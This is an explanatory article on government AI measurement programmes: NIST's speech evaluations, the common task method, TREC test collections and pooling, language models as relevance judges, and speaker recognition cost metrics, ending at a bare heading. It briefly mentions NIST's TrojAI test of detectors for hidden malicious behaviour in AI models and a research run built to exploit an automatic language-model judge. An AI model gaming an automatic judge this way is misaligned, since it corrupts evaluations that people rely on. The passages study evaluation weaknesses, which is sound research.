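# Government Measurement Agencies and Public AI Benchmark Programmes

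## How governments came to measure computer systems

In a public AI evaluation, systems from many developers attempt the same task on the same data, and a government agency publishes the rules and the scores. The main organiser in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It has tested systems that transcribe speech, recognise speakers, translate, search text and video, and match fingerprints and faces. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) reports that the agency had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems.

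NIST is a national measurement institute, which means it keeps the country's reference standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, calibrates other laboratories' instruments against them, and supplies reference materials such as steel samples of known composition. Its discipline is metrology, the science of measurement, which covers definitions, reference materials and the stated uncertainty of results. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. NIST does not compete with the firms whose instruments it checks, so buyers and sellers can both accept its figures.

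The Bureau began to measure computers partly because governments buy them. In the early computer industry, a benchmark was a program that a customer ran on several machines to decide which to buy, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes the practice as fairly common by 1976. Public buyers had a particular need for benchmarks. *More than Marketing?* (2024), drawing on earlier work on computer purchasing, explains that public bodies had to compare vendors thoroughly and fairly, while a private firm could settle for a cheap, rough comparison. The Bureau had already begun testing automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s.

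Accuracy at matching fingerprints has no physical unit, but measuring it requires the same things as measuring a weight, namely a definition of the quantity, reference material, and a procedure that others can repeat. The test data serve as the reference material. NIST defines a metric, loosely, as a function that turns a system's outputs into a number, and a measurement as the application of that metric to a system by a formally described method.

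### Pierce's attack and the funding drought

Formal testing of language technology grew out of a collapse in the field's credibility. John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, did much to cause it. He chaired the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported on machine translation in 1966. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (quoted in Hirst 2013) and thought the technology unnecessary anyway. It recommended funding computational linguistics, the scientific study of language by computer, instead. The US government followed only the negative part of this advice and stopped funding translation research (Liberman 2010, *Fred Jelinek*).

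Three years later Pierce turned to speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people catch only part of what they hear and guess the rest. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), which borrows the letter's title, gives Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a machine that typed whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also objected that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything definite, and he called such work "an experience, not an experiment".

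Bell Laboratories halted its speech recognition research until a researcher on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up again some years later. From 1972 to 1975, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a project that tried to achieve human-like understanding of speech with the artificial intelligence methods of the day, but its sponsors regarded it as a failure. *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015) reports that there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

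Corporate research continued. Jelinek's group at IBM had worked on general dictation since 1972. It addressed Pierce's complaint about method by comparing algorithms on stable sets of training and test recordings and letting a computer calculate the score, so that each trial produced a definite result. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of this method's principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on recognising handwritten characters.

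Charles Wayne, an official on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, made this laboratory habit a condition of public funding in his speech recognition programme, which began in 1986. Every participating group had to work on the same task with the same data, have its results scored by a neutral agency using an objective metric, and explain its methods to the sponsor and its rivals when the results came out. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, judge that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

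Few people liked Wayne's metrics requirement at first. Sceptics who shared Pierce's view replied that you cannot turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure, and researchers felt they were back in first grade. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with older academics who remembered an earlier DARPA that handed out "patient money" with no deliverables attached. One of them dated the agency's insistence on metrics to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, fifteen years after Wayne's programme. Wayne's requirement probably applied to particular speech and language projects long before DARPA came to expect metrics in general.

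### The common task method

Liberman calls Wayne's arrangement the common task method; other writers say "common task framework". It is research organised around one shared task, shared data, a fixed metric and a neutral scorer. A round runs as follows:

1. The sponsor, DARPA in this case, chooses a problem and pays for the work. It consults researchers on a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which it publishes before anything else happens.
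2. A data supplier collects recordings and employs people to transcribe them. It divides the material into training data, from which systems learn, development data, on which teams practise, and evaluation data. The first two go out at the start. The third stays back.
3. The neutral scorer, NIST in the speech tests, writes the scoring software and publishes it at the start as well, so that any team can score itself at home.
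4. Participants build their systems. On the test date they run them on the evaluation recordings, without the transcripts, and return the output.
5. The scorer applies the same program to every team's output.
6. At a closing workshop the participants see the results side by side and explain how they obtained them. Lessons from the workshop feed into the next round's plan and data.

The human transcripts in step 2 are the ground truth, meaning the answers that the scorer treats as correct. They are less reliable than the term suggests, since transcribers mishear words and disagree with one another.

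Holding back the evaluation data helps prevent systems from memorising the answers. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a system's training data. It inflates the score because the system can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. The strictest protection is sealed data, which developers never see; NIST also calls it "sequestered" or "blind". In TrojAI, a NIST test of programs that look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, research teams submit their software and NIST runs it on sequestered data. The speech tests used weaker protection. Teams received the recordings on the test date and could study them afterwards, so each round needed new material.

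That made the method expensive, which is another reason for a public body to take part. *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, by the NIST researcher Soboroff, explains that collecting and labelling documents to test search engines cost more than single research teams could afford, so their data sets stayed small until NIST paid for the work and shared the result.

### Word error rate

The DARPA speech tests scored systems by word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript, word against word, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (*S*), where the system wrote a different word; deletions (*D*), where it left one out; and insertions (*I*), where it added one. With *N* words in the reference,

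WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Lower is better. Because insertions count, a very bad system can exceed 100%.

KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) gives an example of how word error rate is calculated. A user says "wake me up at eight twenty five a m", which is nine words, and the system transcribes it as "wake me pat eight thirty five a m". Replacing "up at" with "pat" counts as one substitution and one deletion, and replacing "twenty" with "thirty" counts as a second substitution. Three errors in nine words give a word error rate of 33.3%.

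The scorer has choices to make even with this short sentence. "Pat" could be aligned with "up" or with "at", and the total is three errors either way, but the list of words the system gets wrong changes. At NIST, Fisher and Fiscus argued in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* for aligning words by similarity of sound, which would pair "pat" with "at". They also described a way to identify cases where a system merges two words or splits one. Written conventions matter more because they can change the error rate. If the scorer compares "Wake me up at 8:25 AM." with "Wake me pat 8:35 AM." and counts the full stop as an item, there are the same three mistakes but only seven items, and the error rate rises to 42.9%. Scores are comparable only if everyone follows the same conventions, which is why the Bureau's David Pallett set down test material, procedures and scoring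 rules for the June 1988 round in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. The metric also gives every word equal weight. Omitting "at" counts as much as substituting "thirty" for "twenty", though only the second error makes the alarm ring ten minutes late.

DARPA started with spoken queries to a database, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and moved in the 1990s to requests for air travel information, according to *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010). Broadcast news followed from 1996 to 1999. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best system in the 1998 news test had a word error rate of 13.5%, down from 16.2% for the best system the year before. At that pace, a fall of one sixth a year, the error rate would halve in about four years. Systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording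 reached 16.1%, about the same as the best unrestricted system a year earlier. Each year's test used new recordings, so some of the change may reflect easier or harder material.

Telephone conversation was much harder. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded calls, error rates had stalled at 20 to 30% around 2000. By 2019 several companies were reporting rates within the range by which human transcribers differ from one another. Church and Hestness declined to conclude that the machines had become as good as people, because two transcribers who disagree may both have a reasonable case, while a computer makes mistakes that no person would. NIST had meanwhile moved on to speech in meetings. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests between 2002 and 2009, in which systems also had to work out who spoke when. Progress has thus followed a separate curve for each kind of speech, and a low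 error rate on an old task is little guide to the rate on a new one.

### Why the method worked, and for which speech

Liberman gives three reasons for the method's success. First, funders could begin because the rules protected them from the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce had denounced, and they could continue because they saw error rates fall, even in years when no marketable product existed. Second, public scoring software let a team make a small change, rescore its system, and keep the change if its score improved, which engineers call hill climbing. Researchers who had complained about two tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. Third, shared data and open methods created a community that groups joined even without DARPA's money.

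He also describes a feedback loop between statistical methods and shared data. Speech is ambiguous, so systems have to choose the most likely interpretation. Statistical methods help them do this and improve with more data, which makes shared collections more valuable. In his experience, error usually falls by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until it levels off at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data.

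By Liberman's count, none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published data set or a formal metric, while all 274 at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods. It is unclear how much of the technical progress the method caused. Liberman also credits the growth of digital text, better statistical methods and faster computers, though he thinks the change in research culture probably mattered more. Some of the academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* saw benchmarks as a by-product of the arrival of statistics and machine learning. Others saw them as a way to keep track of a field that had grown too large for everyone to know everyone.

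Shared tasks can also be artificial. Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed a large gap between systems' scores in academic tests and their performance on the work that government and industry sponsors wanted done. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap" and blame it largely on the assumption that test data and training data come from the same population. In practice the two differ, because topics change and private conversations never enter a training set. The gap had not closed by 2021, when Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues found in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that even leading systems with impressive benchmark results struggled to generalise across uses.

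Liberman raised a similar worry about phonetics, the study of speech sounds. In *Corpus Phonetics* (2018) he criticised laboratory recordings of people reading word lists as artificial, and compared the rhythm of 2,484 audiobook readers with that of people in conversation. The conversational speakers all fell in the tail of the readers' distribution. By the same reasoning, a speech recognition test that uses read speech includes few people who speak like a telephone caller. In recordings of real life, however, accent, topic and noise vary together, so an analyst cannot easily tell which of them caused an error. Liberman was also concerned that some public funders had begun to assume that the large technology companies had solved language technology, and might stop paying for common tasks in areas of no commercial interest.

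### What a NIST result means

Under the federal regulation that governs its calibration and test work, NIST does not approve, recommend or endorse any proprietary product, and companies may not advertise its results in a way that implies it does. The rule suits software at least as well as physical instruments. In 1985, before Wayne's programme began, Pallett wrote that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a speech recogniser, and that well-documented tests on shared data had "informative, though limited, predictive power". NIST took a similar view of AI as a whole in 2021, writing that it did not believe a single meaningful metric for all of AI was possible. Users of benchmarks have often been less careful, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how they came to base scientific claims on benchmarks that were not designed to support them.

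### Terms for other kinds of test

Tasks other than transcription need their own terms. In a detection task, a system must decide whether something is present, such as a particular speaker's voice in a call. A miss is a failure to detect something that is present, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. A detection cost function combines the two error rates into a single score, weighted by how serious each kind of error is and how often the thing to be detected is present. For AI systems, calibration means the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, whereas for instruments it means comparison with a standard. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

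A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Evaluators often test these models on a fixed list of questions. Benchmark accuracy is the share of those questions that a model answers correctly. Generalized accuracy is the share of all questions of that kind that it would be expected to answer correctly, which evaluators can only estimate from the fixed list. The US Commerce Department centre that evaluates frontier models was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

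A Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) is a site, co-funded by the European Union, where companies can try AI products in realistic conditions. The EU's AI Act places its strictest product requirements on AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

Evaluating a search engine requires more elaborate ground truth than a transcript, because many documents can answer one query. Evaluators use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents or other items, a set of questions about them, and the answers that human judges have marked as correct. In 1991 DARPA asked NIST to build a test collection of about a million documents, and that request led to the Text Retrieval Conference.

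## Building a shared test collection: the Text Retrieval Conference

Charles Wayne, the DARPA official behind the speech tests, wanted a large test collection for TIPSTER, DARPA's research programme on searching text, and asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, for help. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, report that Harman suggested giving the data to the public and holding a workshop where research groups could compare their methods. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) took place in Rockville, Maryland, in 1992, with 22 groups.

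Before the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents, so results on it were little help in predicting how well a system would search hundreds of thousands. The first TREC used about 750,000 documents, most of them newspaper and newswire articles.

### The Cranfield design

TREC took its design from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield, in England, in the 1960s. Soboroff describes Cleverdon's collection as 200 queries and 1,400 abstracts of aerospace engineering articles. Cleverdon wanted to find the best way to index the articles, so he compared several fixed vocabularies of subject terms with the plain words of the abstracts.

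The design simplifies searching a good deal, and *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) lists its assumptions. The documents and the users' needs stay fixed, each query gets one ranked list, and a document is relevant if it is on the right topic. Its relevance does not depend on any other document, so five copies of the same news story would count as five successes. The design also assumes that the judgments represent what users in general would want and that somebody has judged every document for every query.

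The last assumption was workable for 1,400 abstracts, but an assessor judging two documents a minute would need about three years of full-time work to get through 750,000 documents for one query.

### Pooling

Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen had proposed a way round this problem, called pooling, in 1975. It starts from a topic, which is TREC's word for a written statement of what somebody wants to find out. The query is whatever a system derives from the topic. NIST's assessors, most of them retired intelligence analysts, write many of the topics themselves. Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, describe the rest of the process:

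1. Each group runs its system on the documents and topics and returns a "run", which is a ranked list of documents for every topic, often 1,000 long.
2. A group that submits several runs lists them in the order in which it would like NIST to judge them. NIST takes the same number from each group, following that order.
3. For each topic, NIST merges the top documents from the selected runs, for instance the first 20 of each, and removes duplicates. What remains is the pool.
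4. An assessor, normally the person who wrote the topic, reads every document in the pool and decides whether it is relevant.
5. NIST scores the runs against these judgments and treats every document outside the pool as not relevant.

If enough different systems contribute their top-ranked documents, the pool should contain nearly all the relevant ones, even though nobody has looked at the documents outside it. This greatly reduces the amount assessors have to read. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes a TREC test on 113.5 million short passages of web text in which assessors read an average of 332 passages per topic. Even so, a typical test takes six contractors two to four weeks.

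### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. A system can usually raise recall by returning more documents, but precision then tends to fall.

Average precision combines the two and takes account of the order of the list. The scorer goes down the ranking, works out the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, adds up these values, and divides by *R*, the number of relevant documents known for the topic:

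AP = (1/*R*) × (sum of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant document).

Suppose assessors know of four relevant documents, and a system places three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth. The document at rank 2 was not in the pool, so nobody has judged it. The table gives the system's score under the usual rule and the score it would get if an assessor judged that document relevant.

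| Rank | Document | Precision under the usual rule | Precision if rank 2 is relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | relevant | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | unjudged | not counted | 2/2 |
| 3 | relevant | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 4 | not relevant | not counted | not counted |
| 5 | not relevant | not counted | not counted |
| 6 | relevant | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| Sum | | 2.17 | 3.67 |
| Known relevant documents (*R*) | | 4 | 5 |
| Average precision | | 0.54 | 0.73 |

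One missing judgment lowers the system's score by 0.19 and can also reverse a comparison. Under the usual rule, a rival that places relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 5 but misses the disputed document scores 0.65, which is higher than the system's score. Once *R* rises to five, the rival drops to 0.52 and falls below the system.

A system that contributed to the pool is largely safe from this problem, because an assessor has read its top documents. Systems that come later, or that work differently from all the contributors, are at greater risk because they are the most likely to return relevant documents that nobody has judged. This matters a great deal because researchers use TREC collections for years after the conference.

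To score a whole test, NIST averages the scores over all topics, weighting each topic equally. Recent tests often grade relevance on a scale and use a measure called nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), on which a perfect ranking scores 1. It gives more credit for highly relevant documents and less for documents far down the list.

### How much the pool and the assessor change the result

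Harman and Justin Zobel separately checked early TREC collections and found relevant documents that the pools had missed. These belonged mostly to topics that already had many relevant documents, and they did not favour particular runs. Zobel then measured how much a run's score would suffer if it had not contributed to the pool. For each contributing run, he removed from the answers the relevant documents that only that run had found, then scored it again. These documents accounted for 0.5% of a run's score on average and 3.5% at most in the 1996 collection, and 2.2% on average in the 1994 collection, differences that seldom change which run scores best.

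Zobel's test removed one run at a time, which left similar systems in the pool. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) reports a harsher test that removed the documents that only one family of search models had found. On TREC-COVID, a collection about the coronavirus, ten pairs of systems changed places in the ranking, and the largest penalty was 0.055 in nDCG. No pair changed places on another collection, NQ, probably because the families retrieved much the same documents. Judging the documents that each new system added removed all 19 ranking errors the researchers found across their collections. A language model made the judgments, and the study did not establish whether they were right, only how gaps in the pool affected the results.

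Pools can also fail because they are too shallow for the collection. In 2005, documents of one common type crowded out the others in the pools for two TREC tests, so the judgments were unfair to any system that retrieved the less common type. TREC has since tried several ways of choosing which documents to judge, including algorithms that learn from the assessor's decisions during judging. These reduce the work but can bias the collection further towards the systems that took part.

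The assessors are another source of doubt, since people disagree about relevance and may even change their own judgments from one day to the next. In 1998 Ellen Voorhees, also at NIST, showed that replacing one assessor's judgments with another's changed the scores but hardly affected the order of the systems. This surprised Soboroff, who wondered how bad the judgments could get before the order changed much. In 2001 he and two colleagues labelled random documents from the pools as relevant, which made the best systems look like the worst.

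Two other researchers later explained why. In the 1999 tests, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, against 3 for each irrelevant one. A system scores well against a random answer key by returning what the others return, but the best systems stand out by finding what the others miss. Voorhees's result therefore holds for assessors who read the documents and disagree about some of them, but not for an arbitrary answer key. The result also limits how a buyer can use a TREC score. An average precision of 0.54 is informative when compared with another system's score on the same collection, but it is not a fixed quantity like a length in metres.

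### How tracks start and end

TREC began with two tasks. Since 1994 it has divided its work into tracks, each with its own task and data, covering subjects including speech recordings, genomics, spam, legal documents and blogs. Organisers abroad borrowed the format for CLEF in Europe, NTCIR in Japan and FIRE in India. The number of groups taking part in TREC peaked at 121 in 2011, fell to 46 in 2023 and rose to 73 in 2025.

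Researchers outside NIST propose most tracks and run them as volunteers. In its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026), NIST asks for a strong advocate, enough interested groups and a suitable document collection. A programme committee chooses among the proposals, including those from existing tracks, which must reapply each year. The committee generally has to end one track to make room for another. NIST tries to supply assessors but no longer promises them, so each proposal must include a plan for writing topics and judging documents without NIST's resources.

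Some tracks have become separate evaluations. Video search was a TREC track in 2001 and 2002 and then became TRECVID. In its main search task, a system receives a sentence such as "A man is putting on a jacket or a t-shirt" and returns up to 1,000 video shots, which assessors pool and judge in the usual way. NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025* explains that the task also included a fixed set of queries from 2022 to 2025 so that NIST could measure progress. The DARPA speech tests had no fixed set of this kind. NIST has now merged TRECVID back into TREC.

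### Tests of retrieval-augmented generation

The most popular track in 2025 was on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. The track began in 2024 and has three main tasks. In the first, systems only retrieve passages. In the second, they write answers from passages the organisers supply, which isolates the quality of the writing. In the third, they do both.

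The topics have grown harder. In 2024 they were real queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, misspellings included, such as "what target stors's policies for shoplifting". For 2025 the organisers wanted requests several sentences long, but writing them by hand was too laborious, so they used software to combine groups of related queries into 105 requests. One covers athletes' pay, inclusion in sport, the business side and the effect of new equipment. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, explain that language models also split each request into smaller questions, which people then checked and edited. Assessors covered 22 of the 105 requests, grading passages from 0 to 4, largely by how many of the smaller questions they answered.

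Pooling is poorly suited to written answers. An assessor's 2025 judgment of a document can be reused when another system retrieves that document in 2027, but a new system writes new sentences, to which the old judgments don't apply. Soboroff and Awad conclude that current methods for generated text do not produce reusable test collections. A related track, RAGTIME, on reports drawn from news in several languages, partly avoids this problem by including a plain search task. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), one purpose of that task is to enrich the pool of judged documents for later use.

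TREC had seven tracks in 2026. NIST's *Call for Participation* lists RAG, RAGTIME, questions about videos, and choosing the right language model for a question. The other three were new and covered following a subject over time, simulating users, and automatic judging.

### Language models as relevance judges

If a language model could judge relevance as well as an assessor, most of the expense would disappear. Bing has used language models alongside expert human labellers since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source version of Bing's method. It gives a model a query and a passage and asks it to grade the passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it). UMBRELA did well on TREC data from 2019 to 2023, but the human judgments in that data were already public, so contamination may have inflated the result.

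The 2024 RAG track allowed a cleaner test, because the organisers collected its queries only shortly before the deadline. NIST's assessors judged passages for 27 topics in the usual way, UMBRELA judged the same passages, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared the two rankings of 77 runs from 19 teams. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in eighteen. When the runs were ranked on each topic separately, tau averaged only 0.55. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace human judges for comparing whole systems, and that having people correct its grades brought no obvious benefit.

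UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. It gave its top grade to 384 passages that the assessor had placed one grade lower, and the two agreed on the top grade for only 263. In some of the disagreements, UMBRELA's grade was the better one. For example, one passage gave clues to the identity of the Roman general Marius without naming him, and UMBRELA identified him while the assessor marked the passage as irrelevant. No second person judged the same topics, so nobody knows whether agreement between two assessors would have been higher than 0.89.

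Soboroff co-authored that study, but he had argued the same year against using language models in this way. Deciding whether a passage is relevant is what a search system does, so a language model that judges relevance is simply another search system, and an evaluation that relies on it measures how closely other systems resemble it. No system can score higher than the model whose judgments serve as the answer key. If a better system finds a relevant passage that the model rejected, the evaluation counts this as a mistake, so judgments by one year's best model would undervalue a better model built the next year.

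Soboroff accepts that human judgments also impose a ceiling, but he considers this less of a problem because search engines exist to serve people, which makes human judgment the right ideal. He would allow a model as judge if it knew something that the tested systems did not, such as human judgments on the same topics. He proves that no system can beat the answer key, but only experiments can show how often the key would rank two systems in the wrong order when both are well below the ceiling.

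Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked for such errors in the same data. Both had contributed to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which had warned that language models are not people and might end up grading other language models. Clarke and Dietz found that the high overall agreement came partly from weak systems, which any judge can tell from strong ones. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, meaning the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. This part of their case is open to doubt, because the leading systems have similar scores, 27 topics are few, and two human assessors might also disagree about the order at the top.

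Their other evidence is stronger. Clarke's team had entered a run designed to exploit an automatic judge. They pooled the results of 15 earlier runs and had a language model grade and rank them. UMBRELA placed the run 5th, and the human assessors placed it 28th. Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. The systems improved by the human judgments, so teams would have an honest reason to do this. But agreement between UMBRELA and the assessors fell from about 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and it became negative among the top five. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, close to perfect, by UMBRELA's judgments, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors'.

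Results from 2025 are consistent with both sides' findings. The RAG track invited teams to submit automatic relevance grades, and the best entries matched the human grade only 30 to 34% of the time on the five-point scale. Yet the organisers' combination of several models again ranked whole search systems in much the same order as the assessors did. Errors on single passages can cancel out over many passages and topics if they affect all systems about equally. That condition did not hold in Clarke and Dietz's simulation, because the systems had incorporated the judge's preferences.

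Written answers are harder to judge. In the 2025 track, human assessors found that the best system's answers fully covered 39% of the essential facts on their list. When GPT-4.1 checked the same answers against the same list, the result was 48%. It gave higher scores than the assessors did to all 20 systems that both had checked.

In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, as judges of answers from three TREC tracks. On the RAG track, their rankings reached a tau of about 0.5 with the official ranking, and agreement was weaker on a measure that gives more weight to the top places. On a track about judging the trustworthiness of news, a simple formula based on matching words and answer length did better than either model. The highest agreement, about 0.7, came on RAGTIME, but a model from the Llama family had produced the official scores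 there, so the figure largely reflects agreement between language models. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably do better, but circularity would remain a problem because developers would have even more reason to build a stronger judge into their systems.

NIST accepts that tests of generated text need automatic scoring, but describes the methods as "research topics rather than accepted practice". It requires any track that uses them to explain how it will validate them, and does not accept agreement with past TREC rankings as sufficient validation. A new track, AutoJudge, tests automatic judges. Teams submit their models' judgments of that year's systems before the human assessments are available, and the organisers, who include Clarke and Dietz, rank the models by how well they agree with the assessors.

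## Choosing a metric and the price of each error: speaker and language recognition

Speaker recognition tests involve less argument about ground truth than search tests do, because people can disagree about whether a document is relevant, but whether a particular person is speaking in a recording is a matter of fact. The choice of metric is more contentious than in search tests, because a system can either miss the target speaker or mistake someone else for them, and these errors may have very different consequences.

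NIST held its first Speaker Recognition Evaluation in 1996, with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) reports about 20 evaluations in all, with the recent ones typically involving hundreds of systems and millions of trials.

### Trials and the two kinds of error

A trial consists of a test recording and enrolment data, which is speech from a known person called the target speaker. The system must decide whether the target speaker is talking in the test recording. The target speaker is talking in a target trial, and somebody else is talking in a non-target trial. The miss rate is the share of target trials that the system rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-target trials that it accepts.

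Because each recording can appear in many trials, a large test needs relatively few speakers. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes an audio test with 132,038 target trials and 5.9 million non-target trials, all from 182 people.

The ground truth can still be uncertain. For an online challenge on telephone speech that opened in 2020, NIST used recordings of people who had answered calls and whose identities nobody had checked. It first treated each phone number as one speaker, then corrected these labels with a speaker recognition system and a great deal of listening (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022, *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge*). A recogniser therefore helped label the data used to test other recognisers. Critics of automatic relevance judges worry about this circularity, although here people also checked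 the labels by ear.

### The equal error rate and the DET curve

A recogniser gives each trial a score and accepts the trial if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. It is easy to understand, but few users would choose that threshold. *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* (Przybocki, Martin and Le, 2006) explains that NIST concentrates on thresholds at which false alarms are much rarer than misses.

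The detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which NIST introduced in the 1996 evaluation, plots the miss rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Its axes give small error rates more room. If the scores of target and non-target trials both follow a normal distribution, the curve is a straight line. A curve nearer the bottom left corner is better, but if two systems' curves cross, which system is better depends on the threshold.

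### The detection cost function

NIST reduces the curve to one number with its detection cost function:

C = C_miss × P_target × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_target) × P_fa.

C_miss and C_fa are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and P_target is the expected share of trials that are target trials. NIST fixes these three values in advance. P_miss and P_fa are the system's miss and false alarm rates in the test.

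In the evaluations up to 2006, a miss cost 10, a false alarm cost 1, and the target rate was 1%. A system that misses 5% of target trials and raises false alarms on 1% of non-target trials then has a cost of

C = 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.005 + 0.0099 = 0.0149.

False alarms make up two thirds of the total, even though each carries a tenth of the weight of a miss, because the formula assumes 99 non-target trials for every target trial.

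A cost of 0.0149 is hard to interpret without knowing the cost of ignoring the audio. A system that rejects every trial has a cost of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and one that accepts every trial has a cost of 0.99. NIST divides by the smaller figure, which gives 0.149. On this normalised scale, a perfect system scores 0 and the best system that ignores the audio scores 1.

The target rate describes an imagined use of the technology and need not match the rate in the test data. Przybocki and colleagues wrote that the parameters reflect applications "of possible interest". The choice of parameters can determine which system scores better. The table compares two invented systems using NIST's parameters. System A misses 5% of targets with 1% false alarms, and system B misses 20% with 0.1% false alarms.

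| Parameters | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Target rate | Normalised cost of A | Normalised cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.149 | 0.210 |
| 2021, first setting | 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| 2021, second setting, and 2024, first setting | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1.040 | 0.299 |
| 2024, second setting | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.040 | 0.399 |

System A does best under the old parameters, but under the 2024 parameters it does worse than a system that rejects everybody. In both 2021 and 2024, the official score is the average of the costs at that year's two settings.

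Strict parameters also require more data, because a test with a few thousand non-target trials cannot measure a very low false alarm rate reliably. When NIST changed the parameters in 2010, the team from Brno University of Technology had to add non-target trials to its development data, as Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020) recall in *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*. NIST used a detection cost again in its 2026 test of vision-language models.

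### From a likelihood ratio to a decision

In the early evaluations, each system made yes-or-no decisions and added a confidence score. In its *Speaker Recognition Evaluation Plan*, NIST (2024) asks only for a score, the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the recording if the target is speaking, divided by its probability if the target is not. A ratio of 20 means the recording is 20 times as probable if the target is speaking.

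The best threshold for this ratio follows from the costs. Call the ratio *r*. Before the system hears the recording, the odds that the target is speaking are P_target to (1 − P_target). The recording multiplies those odds by *r*. Accepting risks a false alarm and rejecting risks a miss, so accepting is cheaper when

C_miss × P_target × *r* > C_fa × (1 − P_target),

that is, when *r* is greater than

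β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − P_target) / P_target.

With costs of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, and a target rate of 1%, β is (1/10) × (0.99/0.01) = 9.9. Its natural logarithm is about 2.29, so the system should accept every trial that scores above 2.29. At this threshold the probability that the target is speaking is one in eleven, but accepting is worthwhile because a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. Under the 2024 parameters the thresholds are about 4.60 and 5.29, and the probability at each is one half.

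In all these settings, a system that ignores the audio has a lower detection cost if it rejects every trial than if it accepts every trial. The normalised cost therefore simplifies to P_miss + β × P_fa, with the same β.

### Actual and minimum cost

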